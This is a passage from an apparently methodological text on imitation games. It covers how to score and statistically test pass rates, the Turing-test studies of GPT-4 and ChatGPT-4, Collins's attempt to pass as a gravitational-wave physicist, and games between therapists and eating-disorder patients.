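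The researchers link the women's choice to what outsiders can learn. Films and television seldom deal accurately with menstruation or hair removal, and women know that a man who has learned about their lives from the screen will have gaps in his knowledge of these subjects.

Women asked more about the body in teams than alone, while men asked less. Both men and women asked less about sex in teams, and only 5 of the 128 questions from women's teams were about it, three of them about contraception. Evans and colleagues argue that single players bring out the variety within a group, while teams bring out what its members expect of one another.

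This gives another way to read the low pass rates for groups in Granada. A man who fails there has failed on the experiences that women in a group agree women have. He might know a good deal about one woman's life and still fail. That common core is the right thing to test if a hospital wants to catch impostors, but questions from individuals may be better for a researcher who wants to know how well husbands understand their wives.

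The judges' reasons also show why they reached their verdicts. Arminen and Simonen quote the reason given by the Christian judge who asked whether anyone could misuse grace. The judge wrote that one respondent clearly knew the subject, while the other's answer was too vague and claimed that grace could not be misused. This verdict is good evidence about the pretender's knowledge because the judge identified a mistake about Christianity, whereas vagueness could count against a pretender in any game.

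Segersven and Henttonen also calculated a sequential ratio for each kind of reason the judges gave. They sorted all 178 turns by the judge's reason, whatever the question was about, so a question about personal taste counted as linguistic if the judge decided it on grammar.

| Ground for the judgement | Turns | Sequential ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
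| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| What the judge believed language models can and cannot do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical presence in a place or situation | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The overall score near 0 was therefore an average of grounds that helped judges and one, language, that misled them. Half of all judges began with language, and those who went by it were wrong far more often than right. If they had ignored it, they might have beaten the machine. This is clear from the judges' reasons but not from the ratio. The last two rows are based on too few turns to mean much.

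Recoding weak guesses as undecided may remove some of the better verdicts. In the study, judges who at some point relied on signs of a personal self finished the game less confident than the others, although those signs led to more right answers than wrong. Low confidence may therefore partly indicate that a judge was using good evidence.

Sorting judges' reasons is a matter of opinion, so two people should do it independently and publish how often they agreed. Segersven and Henttonen each sorted every turn separately and disagreed on 69 of the 178, about four in ten, before they discussed the cases. When Evans and colleagues sorted questions by topic, two people agreed on about 87% of the coded passages. It is easier to see that a question is about sport than to say why a judge disbelieved the answer. Wellyanto and colleagues have no such figure because four researchers built the categories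 through discussion, and they treat that part of their study as exploratory.

The reading also requires knowledge that the arithmetic doesn't. As Collins and colleagues point out, someone who speaks no Polish can compute the pass rate for a game played in Polish. They would need a translation to recognise a question as biographical, an understanding of the local slang to sort the questions by subject, and years among the people concerned to work out which questions nobody dared to ask.

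## Comparing the score with chance

A pass rate means little without a benchmark and an estimate of how much it could vary by chance. The organiser should choose the benchmark before the first game, because the same verdicts can count as a pass by one benchmark and a failure by another.

### Three benchmarks

An identification ratio of 0, the score expected from guessing, is the benchmark for the strongest claim an organiser can make, that nothing in the answers reveals the pretender.

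Turing's figure of 70% correct identifications corresponds to a ratio of 0.40. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, think 50% is a better-justified threshold for the pretender's win rate than the 30% implied by Turing's forecast. They have a good case, since a judge who is right seven times in ten can tell the players apart.

Turing compared the machine with a human pretender in the same game. Here, the organiser has people pose as nurses, with the same kind of judges and the same questions, and compares their pass rate with the machine's. The standard this sets depends on who the pretenders are. Ward clerks would set a high one, but sighted people pretending to be blind in the Cardiff games passed only 14% of the time, so a machine that equalled them would not have achieved much.

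Jones and Bergen needed a comparison with people for another reason. Each of their judges talked for five minutes to a single partner, either a person or a program, and then said whether the partner was human. In this design, 50% is not a natural dividing line, because nothing makes a judge say "human" in half the conversations, and a trusting judge would give any program a high score. The gap between the program's score and the people's is what matters. Judges called GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, human 54% of the time, the real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time.

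ELIZA was included to show that the judges could tell at least one machine from a person. If they had judged it human as often as they judged real people human, the organisers would have learned that their test could not detect a difference. In the nursing game, the textbook reader can serve the same purpose.

### Ten games with ChatGPT-4

In 2025 Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría reported ten three-player games in which interrogators had to tell ChatGPT-4 from a person, and they were right in nine. He compared this result with guessing, which he said would produce it less than 1% of the time, and concluded that the model had failed. He also said that nobody had yet reported a minimally serious run of the test. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes both conclusions and considers the criteria behind them too rigid.

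Giunti separates absolute benchmarks from relative ones. On an absolute benchmark, a perfect imitator reduces the interrogator's accuracy to 50%. A relative benchmark measures how close the machine comes to that ideal, so a machine that wins 30% of its games scores 30/50, or 0.6. This score is equivalent to the Cardiff pass rate. It usefully replaces pass or fail with a matter of degree, but someone still has to decide what score is high enough.

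Giunti also calculates the probability differently and gets 2.1%. The other, lower figure matches the chance of exactly nine right answers in ten, which is 10 in 1,024. The usual test also counts the other results at least as lopsided in either direction, which are ten right, one right and none right. That gives 22 in 1,024, or 2.1%.

Either figure is small enough to conclude that these interrogators did better than guessing, so Restrepo Echavarría is right by the benchmark he chose. The size of their advantage is uncertain, because nine out of ten is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Interrogators who are right 70% of the time would get at least nine out of ten in about one such series in seven, so the ten games cannot show that ChatGPT-4 fell short of Turing's forecast. To that extent, Giunti's objection to a flat verdict of failure is fair.

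### Why a non-significant result is not a pass

A significance test gives the p-value, which is the probability that judges who were only guessing would produce a result at least as far from chance as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that their language model would pass if the final identification ratio did not differ significantly from 0. Their Finnish judges gave 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided verdicts, and the p-value was 0.865, so the model passed.

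Under this rule, the fewer games the organiser runs, the easier it is to pass. If judges are right in eight games out of ten, the p-value is still 0.11, so a pretender caught four times in five would count as passing. Jones and Bergen had pointed out in an earlier paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), that success seems to require confirming the hypothesis of no difference. A significance test can provide evidence against that hypothesis but can't confirm it.

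A confidence interval is more informative, and an organiser can work one out by hand:

1. Score each verdict 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if undecided. The average is the identification ratio, here 1/36, or 0.03.
2. Find the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Here it is 0.97.
3. Divide it by the square root of the number of judges. The square root of 36 is 6, which gives a standard error of 0.16.
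4. Go about two standard errors either side of the average. This gives a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36.

A ratio of 0.36 would mean that judges who always chose were right 68 times in 100. The Finnish result is therefore compatible with fairly good detection at one end of the interval and, at the other, with judges picking the machine as the person 65 times in 100, so it is not evidence that the two are indistinguishable. But 0.40 lies just outside the interval, so the 36 verdicts do suggest that the model beat Turing's forecast.

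The number of games also limits how small a difference from chance a test can detect. If judges were right 60% of the time, a test on 36 games would give a non-significant result about three times in four.

People often mistake such a result for proof of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles, almost all of which had relied on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that such a result can arise either because there is no difference worth caring about or because there is one but the data are too few or too variable to reveal it.

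### Testing for equivalence

No experiment can prove that a ratio is exactly 0, but an organiser can use an equivalence test to rule out every ratio large enough to matter. The method comes from drug research, where a manufacturer may need to show that a cheaper copy of a drug works as well as the original.

Before seeing the data, the organiser must choose a margin around the chance score and treat any result within it as near enough to guessing. Otherwise, the organiser could widen the margin until the pretender passes. For judges who always choose, a margin of ±0.2 covers being right between 40% and 60% of the time. Tomek and colleagues say that no rule fixes the margin for every field, and advise researchers to justify their choice and state it prominently. A hospital, for example, might ask how much better than chance its nurses would have to be to be useful at spotting impostors.

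The organiser then tests whether the data would be surprising if the true ratio were 0.2 or more and, separately, whether they would be surprising if it were −0.2 or less. If the data would be surprising in both cases, the organiser may call the pretender equivalent within the margin. Lakens calls this procedure two one-sided tests. At the usual 5% level, checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin gives the same verdict.

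For the Finnish verdicts, the 90% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.30. It extends beyond the margin at both ends, so the games have shown neither equivalence nor a difference. The following table illustrates the four possible outcomes that Lakens distinguishes, using a margin of ±0.2. The first three rows are invented, and all four assume the Finnish standard deviation.

| Judgements | IR | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
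|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.13 | Equivalent, and not significantly different from guessing |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.11 to 0.49 | Different from guessing |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.16 | Different from guessing, but by less than the margin |
| 36 | 0.03 | −0.25 to 0.30 | −0.30 to 0.36 | Undetermined |

In the third row, judges do reliably better than chance, but they would be right only 55 times in 100. An organiser who had good reasons for choosing ±0.2 should accept this as a pass and also report the small difference.

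Power is the probability that a test will reach the conclusion it is looking for when that conclusion is true. For an equivalence test with 80% power, when judges really are guessing, the number of judgements is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × SD² ÷ margin²

With a standard deviation (SD) of 0.97 and a margin of ±0.2, this comes to about 200 independent judgements. A margin of ±0.1 requires four times as many, about 800, while ±0.3 requires about 90. With only 36 judgements, the margin would have to be about ±0.47, and the organiser would call a pretender equivalent even if judges caught it 73 times in 100.

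If the organiser cares only about whether judges can catch the pretender, and not about whether they prefer it, one half of the test and about 145 judgements are enough. If the benchmark is a human pretender, both pass rates are uncertain, so each kind of pretender needs about 400 judgements to show that the two ratios differ by less than 0.2. Turing's own standard therefore needs four times as many judgements in total as a comparison with guessing.

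### Scores below chance

Suppose that nurses judge 100 games and pick the pretender as the real nurse in 70. The ratio is −0.40 and the pass rate is 140%. The judges have told the two apart more consistently than they would by guessing, but they have usually attached the wrong labels, which makes the pretender look highly successful. Anyone who knew of this pattern could reverse every verdict and be right 70% of the time.

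*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes the related point that an ideal imitator should not exceed 50%. A pretender may beat the genuine player by being more typical than any real member, as a therapist did at the Dutch clinic. This is evidence of knowledge, but not of being indistinguishable.

The margin should normally have a lower end as well as an upper one. A pretender who scores −0.40 over 100 games has fooled the judges but failed the test of equivalence, and the organiser should report both results.

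### Shared questions, answers and judges

All these calculations assume that the judgements are independent. In the four-step method they are far from independent, because about ten dialogues share each question set and its genuine answers, and one careless judge affects eight results.

Medical researchers meet the same problem when they recruit many patients from a few clinics. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

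design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are all alike. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

If 200 dialogues are built on 20 question sets, with ten dialogues per set and a correlation of 0.1 between dialogues in the same set, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The 200 dialogues are then equivalent to about 105 independent ones, and confidence intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide as those from the simple method, which treats all the dialogues as independent.

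The correlation of 0.1 is only an assumption, but even a modest correlation has large effects. In Palermo, 189 pretenders answered 6 question sets, and on the same assumption their dialogues are worth about 47 independent ones. Recruiting more pretenders would hardly help, because as the clusters grow, the effective number approaches the number of sets divided by the correlation. Six sets could therefore never be worth more than 60 independent dialogues, or 20 sets more than 200. A higher correlation would lower these limits. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which everyone in a cluster is identical and there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them.

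An organiser who needs the equivalent of 200 independent judgements should therefore collect more question sets. With ten dialogues per set and a correlation of 0.1, the organiser needs 380 dialogues on 38 sets. If the budget is fixed at 200 dialogues, 40 sets with five pretenders each give the equivalent of about 143 independent judgements, compared with 105 for 20 sets with ten each.

Collins and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that with 200 dialogues a difference of 10 to 15 points between two pass rates is statistically significant. If those dialogues carry only as much information as 105 independent ones, the difference must be roughly 14 to 21 points, which affects some published comparisons.

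Their analysis of the Granada games also treated each dialogue as independent. On that basis, the pass rate of women posing as men fell when groups instead of individuals wrote the questions, with a p-value of 0.011. With a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.07, which is not significant by the usual convention. The larger drop for men posing as women would still be significant. The repeat round in Granada is better evidence for both drops than either p-value.

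The simplest remedy is to calculate a pass rate for each question set and analyse those rates, so that 20 sets count as 20 observations. Collins and colleagues already calculate such rates to compare sets. The method is crude, but it doesn't exaggerate the evidence, provided each judge's verdicts count towards different sets and the organiser watches for judges who are unusually suspicious or trusting.

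Games played by a machine can also share a model and a set of instructions. If they all do, the result applies only to that model and those instructions, however many judges take part.

### Sensitivity and bias

Some researchers show judges one answer at a time and ask whether it is genuine. The proportion of correct replies depends on both how well the judge can tell genuine answers from imitations and how readily the judge says "genuine". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, provides a separate measure of each.

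Suppose that three nurses each read 100 genuine answers and 100 imitations.

| Judge | Genuine answers called genuine | Imitations called genuine | Right out of 200 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 69 | 31 | 138 | 1.0 |
| Trusting | 84 | 50 | 134 | 1.0 |
| Very trusting | 98 | 85 | 113 | 1.0 |

The last nurse is just as good as the first at telling the answers apart. She is right far less often only because she needs very little evidence to call an answer genuine.

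**Sensitivity**, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", captures what the three have in common. The organiser converts each of the two proportions into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(genuine answers called genuine) − z(imitations called genuine)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the normal curve below which that proportion of cases lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the trusting nurse, 84% gives 0.99 and 50% gives 0, so the difference, d′, is about 1. A judge who cannot tell genuine answers from imitations has a d′ of 0, whatever their bias. The formula assumes that genuine answers and imitations vary equally in how convincing they are. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* warns that this is often untrue in experiments on perception. There is also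 no reason to expect genuine nurses' answers to vary exactly as much as their imitators' do.

In a game with two hidden respondents, the judge needs no such threshold. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains that in experiments of this type, the observer can compare the two responses and choose the stronger. A bias towards "genuine" cannot affect the choice, but a bias towards whichever answer appears first can, so the software should put the genuine answer first in a random half of the games.

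Comparing two answers is also easier than judging one, because each answer supplies evidence. For unbiased judges:

- share right on single answers = Φ(d′ ÷ 2)
- share right on pairs = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 0.94, judges are right about 68% of the time on single answers and 75% on pairs. The identification ratio would be 0.36 for single answers and 0.49 for pairs, although the judges and the answers are equally good in both formats. An organiser cannot compare the two percentages directly, but can convert both to d′ and compare those values.

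Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. Against a 50% dividing line, the first figure would suggest that judges could not tell the two apart, but the difference between the rates gives a d′ of about 0.34. Judges with that sensitivity would be right about 60% of the time if they could compare the program with a person. In a real three-player game they might do better, since they could put the same question to both.

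### The street-crossing study

Arsal and colleagues rebuilt the imitation game so that they could measure d′. They present their changes as an adaptation for psychologists, but their reasons amount to a list of weaknesses in the Cardiff blindness experiment. A judge who compares two answers may do badly because the genuine one happens to be weak, even if the imitation is no better than usual. Some judges ask harder questions than others, so pretenders face tests of unequal difficulty. Blind judges met only sighted pretenders, and sighted judges only blind ones, so there was no measure of how well either group would do at the other's task. Some players took several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent.

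They replaced the judges' questions with a single task. Eight blind people and eight sighted people imagined crossing a road at a junction with traffic lights, and said aloud what they would notice and decide. Seven of the blind people had been so from birth, and the eighth from the age of three. The sighted people had no frequent contact with blind people. Each person did the task once as themselves and once as a member of the other group, trying to convince an imaginary blindfolded listener. The researchers transcribed the 32 accounts without the hesitations and repetitions.

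They then recruited 221 judges: 46 blind people, 136 sighted people, and 39 sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around and had done so for 13 years on average. Every judge assessed all 32 accounts, one at a time. For one half, the judge had to say whether each account came from a blind person or a sighted pretender, and for the other half, whether it came from a sighted person or a blind pretender.

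The judges made 7,072 judgements, of which 4,206, or 59%, were right. These judgements are far from independent, since each judge made 32 of them and each account received 221. The researchers used a mixed model, which estimates the effects of interest while allowing for differences between individual judges, accounts and speakers. It predicts how likely a judge is to reply "genuine", given the type of account, the half of the task and the judge's group. In this model, d′ is the effect of the type of account, and the bias is the general tendency to reply "genuine".

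Judges leaned towards "genuine" overall, and blind judges did so most. By the model's estimates, a typical judge accepted about 72% of the genuine accounts and 51% of the imitations.

| Judges | d′ for spotting sighted pretenders (95% interval) | d′ for spotting blind pretenders (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 (0.61 to 1.26) | 0.24 (−0.08 to 0.57) |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 (0.35 to 1.01) | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.73) |
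| Sighted | 0.44 (0.15 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.37 to 0.96) |

In the model, accounts differed from one another more than judges did. If the sighted judges' 2,176 judgements of the accounts of blind people and their imitators had been independent, the interval around 0.44 would have been about ±0.11, but the model gives ±0.29. Another thousand judges would hardly have narrowed this interval, because they would have read the same accounts from the same 16 people.

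Blind judges were best at spotting sighted pretenders, as the researchers expected. Sighted judges had a d′ of 0.67 against blind pretenders, well above the chance score of 0 that the researchers had expected. Arsal and colleagues conclude that blind people lack the interactional expertise to pass as sighted. They suggest that a person who has never seen may be unable to say convincingly what seeing is like, which is closer to Dreyfus's view than to Collins's.

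The street-crossing result differs from the Cardiff result, but the two studies used different formats. If every Cardiff judge committed to an answer, the ratios of 0.86 and 0.13 correspond to a d′ of about 2.1 for blind judges and 0.2 for sighted ones, compared with 0.94 and 0.67 in the street-crossing study. Blind judges may have done much better at Cardiff because they wrote their own questions and could follow up a suspicious answer. It is harder to explain why sighted judges did worse there. Their questions may have been poor, or the Cardiff pretenders may have been better at the task, since they had lost their sight in early childhood and most of those in the street-crossing study had never been able to see. A single task about moving through traffic may also have been unusually hard for people who had never seen traffic.

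The left-hand column is harder to interpret because the accounts differed in length. Genuine accounts by blind people averaged 338 words and imitations by sighted people averaged 184, so a judge could have done quite well by calling the longer accounts genuine. Some of this difference is fair evidence, because blind people have more to say about listening for parallel traffic, finding the button and lining up with the kerb. But the blind speakers also gave their genuine account first and the sighted speakers gave their imitation first, so practice or tiredness may have contributed. Length can't explain the right-hand column, where genuine accounts averaged 85 words and imitations 77. It also can't easily explain why blind judges did better than sighted judges, who read the same accounts.

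Two of the paper's conclusions wrongly treat a non-significant result as no difference. The researchers say that the blind judges' d′ of 0.24 is evidence of chance performance because its interval includes 0. The interval also includes 0.57, which would mean judging about 66% of pairs correctly. They also say that mobility specialists seem to have no better insight than other sighted people, because the difference between 0.68 and 0.44 had a p-value of 0.076. The specialists scored higher, about halfway between the sighted and blind judges, and the study was not precise enough to show whether their years among blind people had helped. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did no power analysis beforehand.

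They also acknowledge a larger drawback, that judges who cannot write questions cannot reveal what their group thinks distinguishes it from outsiders or follow up on an odd reply. An organiser can let judges write questions and still get a better analysis. The same kind of mixed model can handle ordinary games, with the question set, the judge and the non-pretender as the sources of shared variation, as long as the organiser has recorded which of them belonged to each dialogue.

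## Testing one person or one profession

A hospital cannot learn from a group's pass rate whether one ward clerk talks like a nurse. To find out, it needs a game in which several nurses judge that clerk's answers. Collins is the best-known person to have taken such a test. He tried to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist.

### Collins among the physicists

Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, more than twenty years before he began attending the conferences that made him fluent in their language. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes how he tested that fluency.

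A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and the sociologist Harry Collins and a second physicist in the field answered them. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the questions and both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins, and had to say which. Seven said they could not tell, and two chose Collins as the physicist. *Nature* reported the result in July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", and UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) gave the same counts. Collins dislikes the suggestion that this was a hoax, because he thinks he passed by understanding the physics.

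In a blog post titled *Another hoax in physics?*, the physicist Rivelles (2006) reproduces three of the questions and calls them far from trivial. One asks whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. Another concerns an interferometer, which uses laser light to compare the lengths of two arms. It asks whether a radio wave could have the same effect on the instrument as a gravitational wave if the mirrors at the ends of the arms carried equal and opposite electric charges.

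A respondent can make progress with that question without calculating anything. The wave's electric field pushes the two mirrors in opposite directions, so one arm can lengthen while the other shortens, as they do in a gravitational wave. But a respondent who had only memorised facts about detectors would probably never have met a charged mirror. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins says that some of the questions were new to him and gave him a fright, but he found he could work out the answers. If so, his answers are better evidence of understanding than a rehearsed reply.

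### The restrictions

Collins and Evans name four restrictions on this game:

- The questioner could not ask for mathematics or algebra.
- The questioner could not ask personal questions, such as who supervised the respondent's doctorate.
- The organisers edited the dialogue to remove obvious signs of personal style.
- The judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers.

The ban on mathematics has attracted the most criticism. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), points out that a single mathematical problem would surely expose a sociologist. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do not calculate in meetings or when refereeing papers, and that many do not need mathematics at all. The reviewer put this argument to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who replied that mathematics was central to his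 work.

The reviewer is right about physicists' work, but the game tests conversation, and much of what physicists tell one another over lunch contains no equations. The ban on mathematics is reasonable if the organiser reports the result as a pass in non-mathematical conversation. Collins told Scientific American that he did not claim he could pass for a physicist without that limit.

### What nine verdicts can show

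None of the nine judges identified the physicist. If each had the same chance, p, of doing so from this dialogue, the chance that all nine would fail is (1 − p)⁹, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.28. The organiser can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 28%, so more than a quarter of the field's physicists might still be able to pick out the right person. The chance score here is not 50%, because judges were free to say that they could not tell, and a judge who always did so would never be right.

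Even the 28% applies only to this dialogue. Using more judges would have made the figure more precise for these seven questions and two sets of answers, but would not have shown how judges would do with others. Seven different questions might have covered a topic Collins had missed, and a different physicist might have written answers that were easier to recognise as genuine.

An organiser who tests one person should therefore work on the questions before adding judges. For the ward clerk, nine nurses could each write three questions, nine others could each answer one of these sets, and two fresh judges could read each dialogue. The clerk would answer 27 questions instead of seven, but the result would no longer depend on one questioner and one non-pretender.

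The nine verdicts also don't show whether these judges would have caught a poor imitation. When Collins repeated the test in 2015, he included people he expected to do worse.

### Marks out of 32

By 2015, Collins was going to only about one of the field's meetings a year, and he suspected that his expertise was fading. Sathyaprakash, a professor of physics at Cardiff who had helped with the first game, wrote eight new questions. One asked whether researchers could disentangle the signals from two identical pairs of merging neutron stars that arrived one second apart. Another asked which telescopes astronomers should use if they received an alert a day after the event.

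Nine people answered all eight questions:

- three gravitational-wave physicists (the specialists);
- three astronomers or astrophysicists from the specialists' own department;
- two social scientists who knew Collins's work on gravitational waves and on imitation games (the informed social scientists);
- Collins.

This produced 72 answers. Collins shuffled them individually, so markers could not easily let one good answer raise their opinion of the same person's next one. Markers did not have to choose between two respondents. They gave each answer 4 points if the writer seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if the writer seemed to understand it, 2 if the writer was unconvincing and 1 if the writer seemed not to know it. Totals could range from 8 to 32.

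The table gives the average totals Collins reports. He recruited the two outside physicists, who worked on particle physics and theoretical optics, some time after the main exercise.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 other specialists | Marked by 2 informed social scientists | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by 2 outside physicists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
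| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 | 28 |

In the specialists' marking, Collins scored two points below the specialists and six above the astronomers and astrophysicists, which put him three quarters of the way from the astronomers' and astrophysicists' score to the specialists'. The specialists' own 27 is the sensible benchmark, since even they did not convince their colleagues every time.

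The astronomers and astrophysicists did surprisingly badly. They averaged 19, when a total of 16 would mean that every answer was unconvincing. The best of them told Collins that he or she had relied on seminars, papers read for committees and popular science articles.

The reviewer in Physics World also argued that a physicist from a different field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist with interactional expertise. The 2015 marks are evidence that general training in physics does not give someone a specialist's understanding of gravitational waves. They do not settle who would be the better referee, because a referee may have to check a derivation or a data analysis, and the questions did not test that.

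### Markers who know less

The less the markers knew, the less they separated the groups. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was 10 points in the specialists' marking, 7 in the informed social scientists' and 3 in that of the other social scientists, who gave everybody between 17 and 20. Collins concludes that the public is easy to fool because all experts look alike to it. Two markers are weak evidence about the public, but an organiser should expect this pattern, and it is a good reason not to accept a pass awarded by outsiders.

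The outside physicists fit the pattern less well, and their average combines two very different sets of marks. One physicist gave every group between 17 and 19, which Collins describes as close to random. The other gave the specialists 25, Collins 19 and everyone else 18. This marker separated the specialists from the rest almost as sharply as their own colleagues did, and clearly placed Collins with the rest.

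Collins finds this puzzling and suspects that style played a part. Perhaps the specialists wrote like physicists, and another physicist noticed without being able to judge the content. If so, an organiser would have to decide whether writing like a physicist is an irrelevant clue or part of the language that Collins was trying to speak. One marker's totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but they suggest that a candidate may satisfy the specialists and still sound wrong to a physicist outside the specialism.

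### Collins marks the physicists

Collins also marked all 72 answers, four months after writing his own eight. He recognised only two of his own. He gave himself 28 and the specialists 23, but people tend to approve of their own answers, and he thinks he overmarked himself by two or three points. He then went back over the specialists' answers that he had marked down.

He had marked one of them carelessly and misjudged two others because his knowledge was out of date. The most revealing case concerned the reasons for building the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, underground. Collins believed that the main reason was the wind, which changes the density of the air and so alters its gravitational pull on the mirrors, and that going a short way down would be enough to reduce this effect. He had learned this when he was close to the field and it was a standard view. Specialists had since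 found that the wind mattered little and that the serious problem was tiny seismic ripples in the ground, which they could escape only by going much deeper, so Collins had wrongly marked them down.

Without these two misjudgements, he would have given the specialists 25 instead of 23, and he takes the two-point difference as a measure of how much his expertise had faded. Correcting the careless mark would have added another point.

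Collins argues that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one, so an organiser could test a ward clerk by having her mark nurses' answers. She could mark twenty nurses' answers in the time it takes her to write a few of her own, and the organiser could then ask her about every good answer she rejected. Her reasons might show that she was thinking of a procedure the ward had abandoned years before.

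Specialists know which of their colleagues to take seriously. Collins felt the loss of this knowledge most, but the 2015 test did not measure it. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew about 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He thinks he could fill his technical gaps with a few emails or phone calls, but that learning how competent and how biased people are takes years.

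A questioner could test this by asking how much weight to give a claim by a particular scientist. The usual ban on personal questions would probably exclude that question, since it asks about a named person. An organiser who wants to know whether a journalist or a project manager understands a field should consider allowing such questions and make sure that the non-pretender knows the people too.

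### What marks add to a guess

A forced choice produces one verdict on a whole dialogue. Marking each answer shows how far a candidate is from the specialists and which answers were weak, and the result does not depend on a single non-pretender who may have performed unusually badly. Marking also lets the organiser include weak respondents to check that the markers can recognise them.

Some markers are stricter than others, so the organiser can compare two totals only if the same people awarded both. Collins gave the specialists 23 when their colleagues gave them 27, and only part of that gap came from his mistakes. The scale may also lead markers to judge whether an answer is correct, when they should judge whether a member of the group would have given it. A specialist may then lose marks for an unusual opinion, and an able student may gain them for answers learned from a textbook.

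It is also unclear whether the two points between Collins and the specialists matter. Collins calls the two scores effectively similar because the other groups scored so much lower. That is fair as a description of the averages, but they do not show whether he fell within the specialists' range. If one of the three specialists had scored 24, Collins would have had a strong case. If all three had scored 27, an expert judge might well have spotted him in a forced choice. The organiser should publish every respondent's total.

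The test left several things uncontrolled. Collins organised it, took it and marked it, and the question-setter worked at his university. Each comparison group had only two or three people. The astronomers and astrophysicists worked alongside the specialists, so they may have known more about gravitational waves than most physicists do, and the informed social scientists had read about the subject through Collins. Choosing these two groups probably narrowed the gaps in scores, which makes their low scores more convincing.

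### Therapists and their patients

Dietitians and therapists may spend years talking to people about an illness they have never had themselves, so health care is an obvious place to look for interactional expertise. A profession's score in the imitation game might also matter to its patients. Evans and Crocker's 2013 study of dietitians dealt with people who have a chronic illness.

The fullest results come from the Dutch eating-disorder clinic. Its six therapists had treated eating disorders for 3 to 25 years, and none had ever been diagnosed with one. The eight patients had lived with theirs for 2 to 15 years. In six games, patients judged while a therapist posed as a patient, and in the other six, therapists judged while a patient posed as a therapist. The researchers had first thought of testing the therapists, but according to *Understanding Each Other In The Medical Encounter*, the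 clinic's director wanted the games to run in both directions, partly so that they would feel less like an examination of the staff.

The patients identified the pretender in two of their six games, and both times they were more unsure than sure. The therapists identified the pretender in five of their six games and were fairly or very confident in four of those five. If every choice is counted, however unsure the judge was, the therapists' pass rate as patients was 133%, and the patients' pass rate as therapists was 33%.

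The immersion account predicts this direction, since therapy sessions are about the patient's life and seldom about the therapist's. Wehrens and Walters are too generous in suggesting that the result might generalise because it agrees with the theory. A difference this large would appear about one time in four even if the two groups of judges were equally good. Each therapist posed as a patient only once, which is far too little to rank the therapists by how well they understand patients.

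The dialogues are more useful than the counts. The therapists understood their patients' fear of losing control, but some had trouble with other parts of the patients' lives. One therapist described a mirror as something functional. In the discussion afterwards, a patient said that what she saw in a mirror could affect her whole day, and that she used to stand in front of one for a long time looking for proof that she was too fat. The therapists also struggled when a judge asked what was hardest to share "from the point of view of your eating disorder". One wondered whether this meant only the eating or everything that came with it.

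The patients thought of therapy as following a protocol. When a judge asked how to begin a first meeting, the real therapist mentioned putting the client at ease, while the patient said only that she would introduce herself and explain how the conversation would go. The judge found this too businesslike. One patient later admitted that she had tried too hard to use protocols and fancy terms. Patients did better on problems they had experienced as patients. Asked how to treat a client who had been vegan for a year, one said she would find out whether the eating disorder was behind the choice, and the judge began to doubt an earlier verdict.

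Wehrens and Walters call the game a "can opener" because it brings out topics on which the two groups misunderstand each other. Twelve games are enough to find such topics, provided the organiser treats them as leads to follow up with more patients.

### Whether the game works as training

Arsal and colleagues cite earlier work that discussed the game as a training tool for medical practitioners. The idea is attractive because a therapist who has to answer as a patient soon finds out what he or she does not know. At the clinic, the learning seems to have happened mainly in the three conversations that followed the games. Each group had its own, and then everyone met for an hour, when the patient explained about the mirror.

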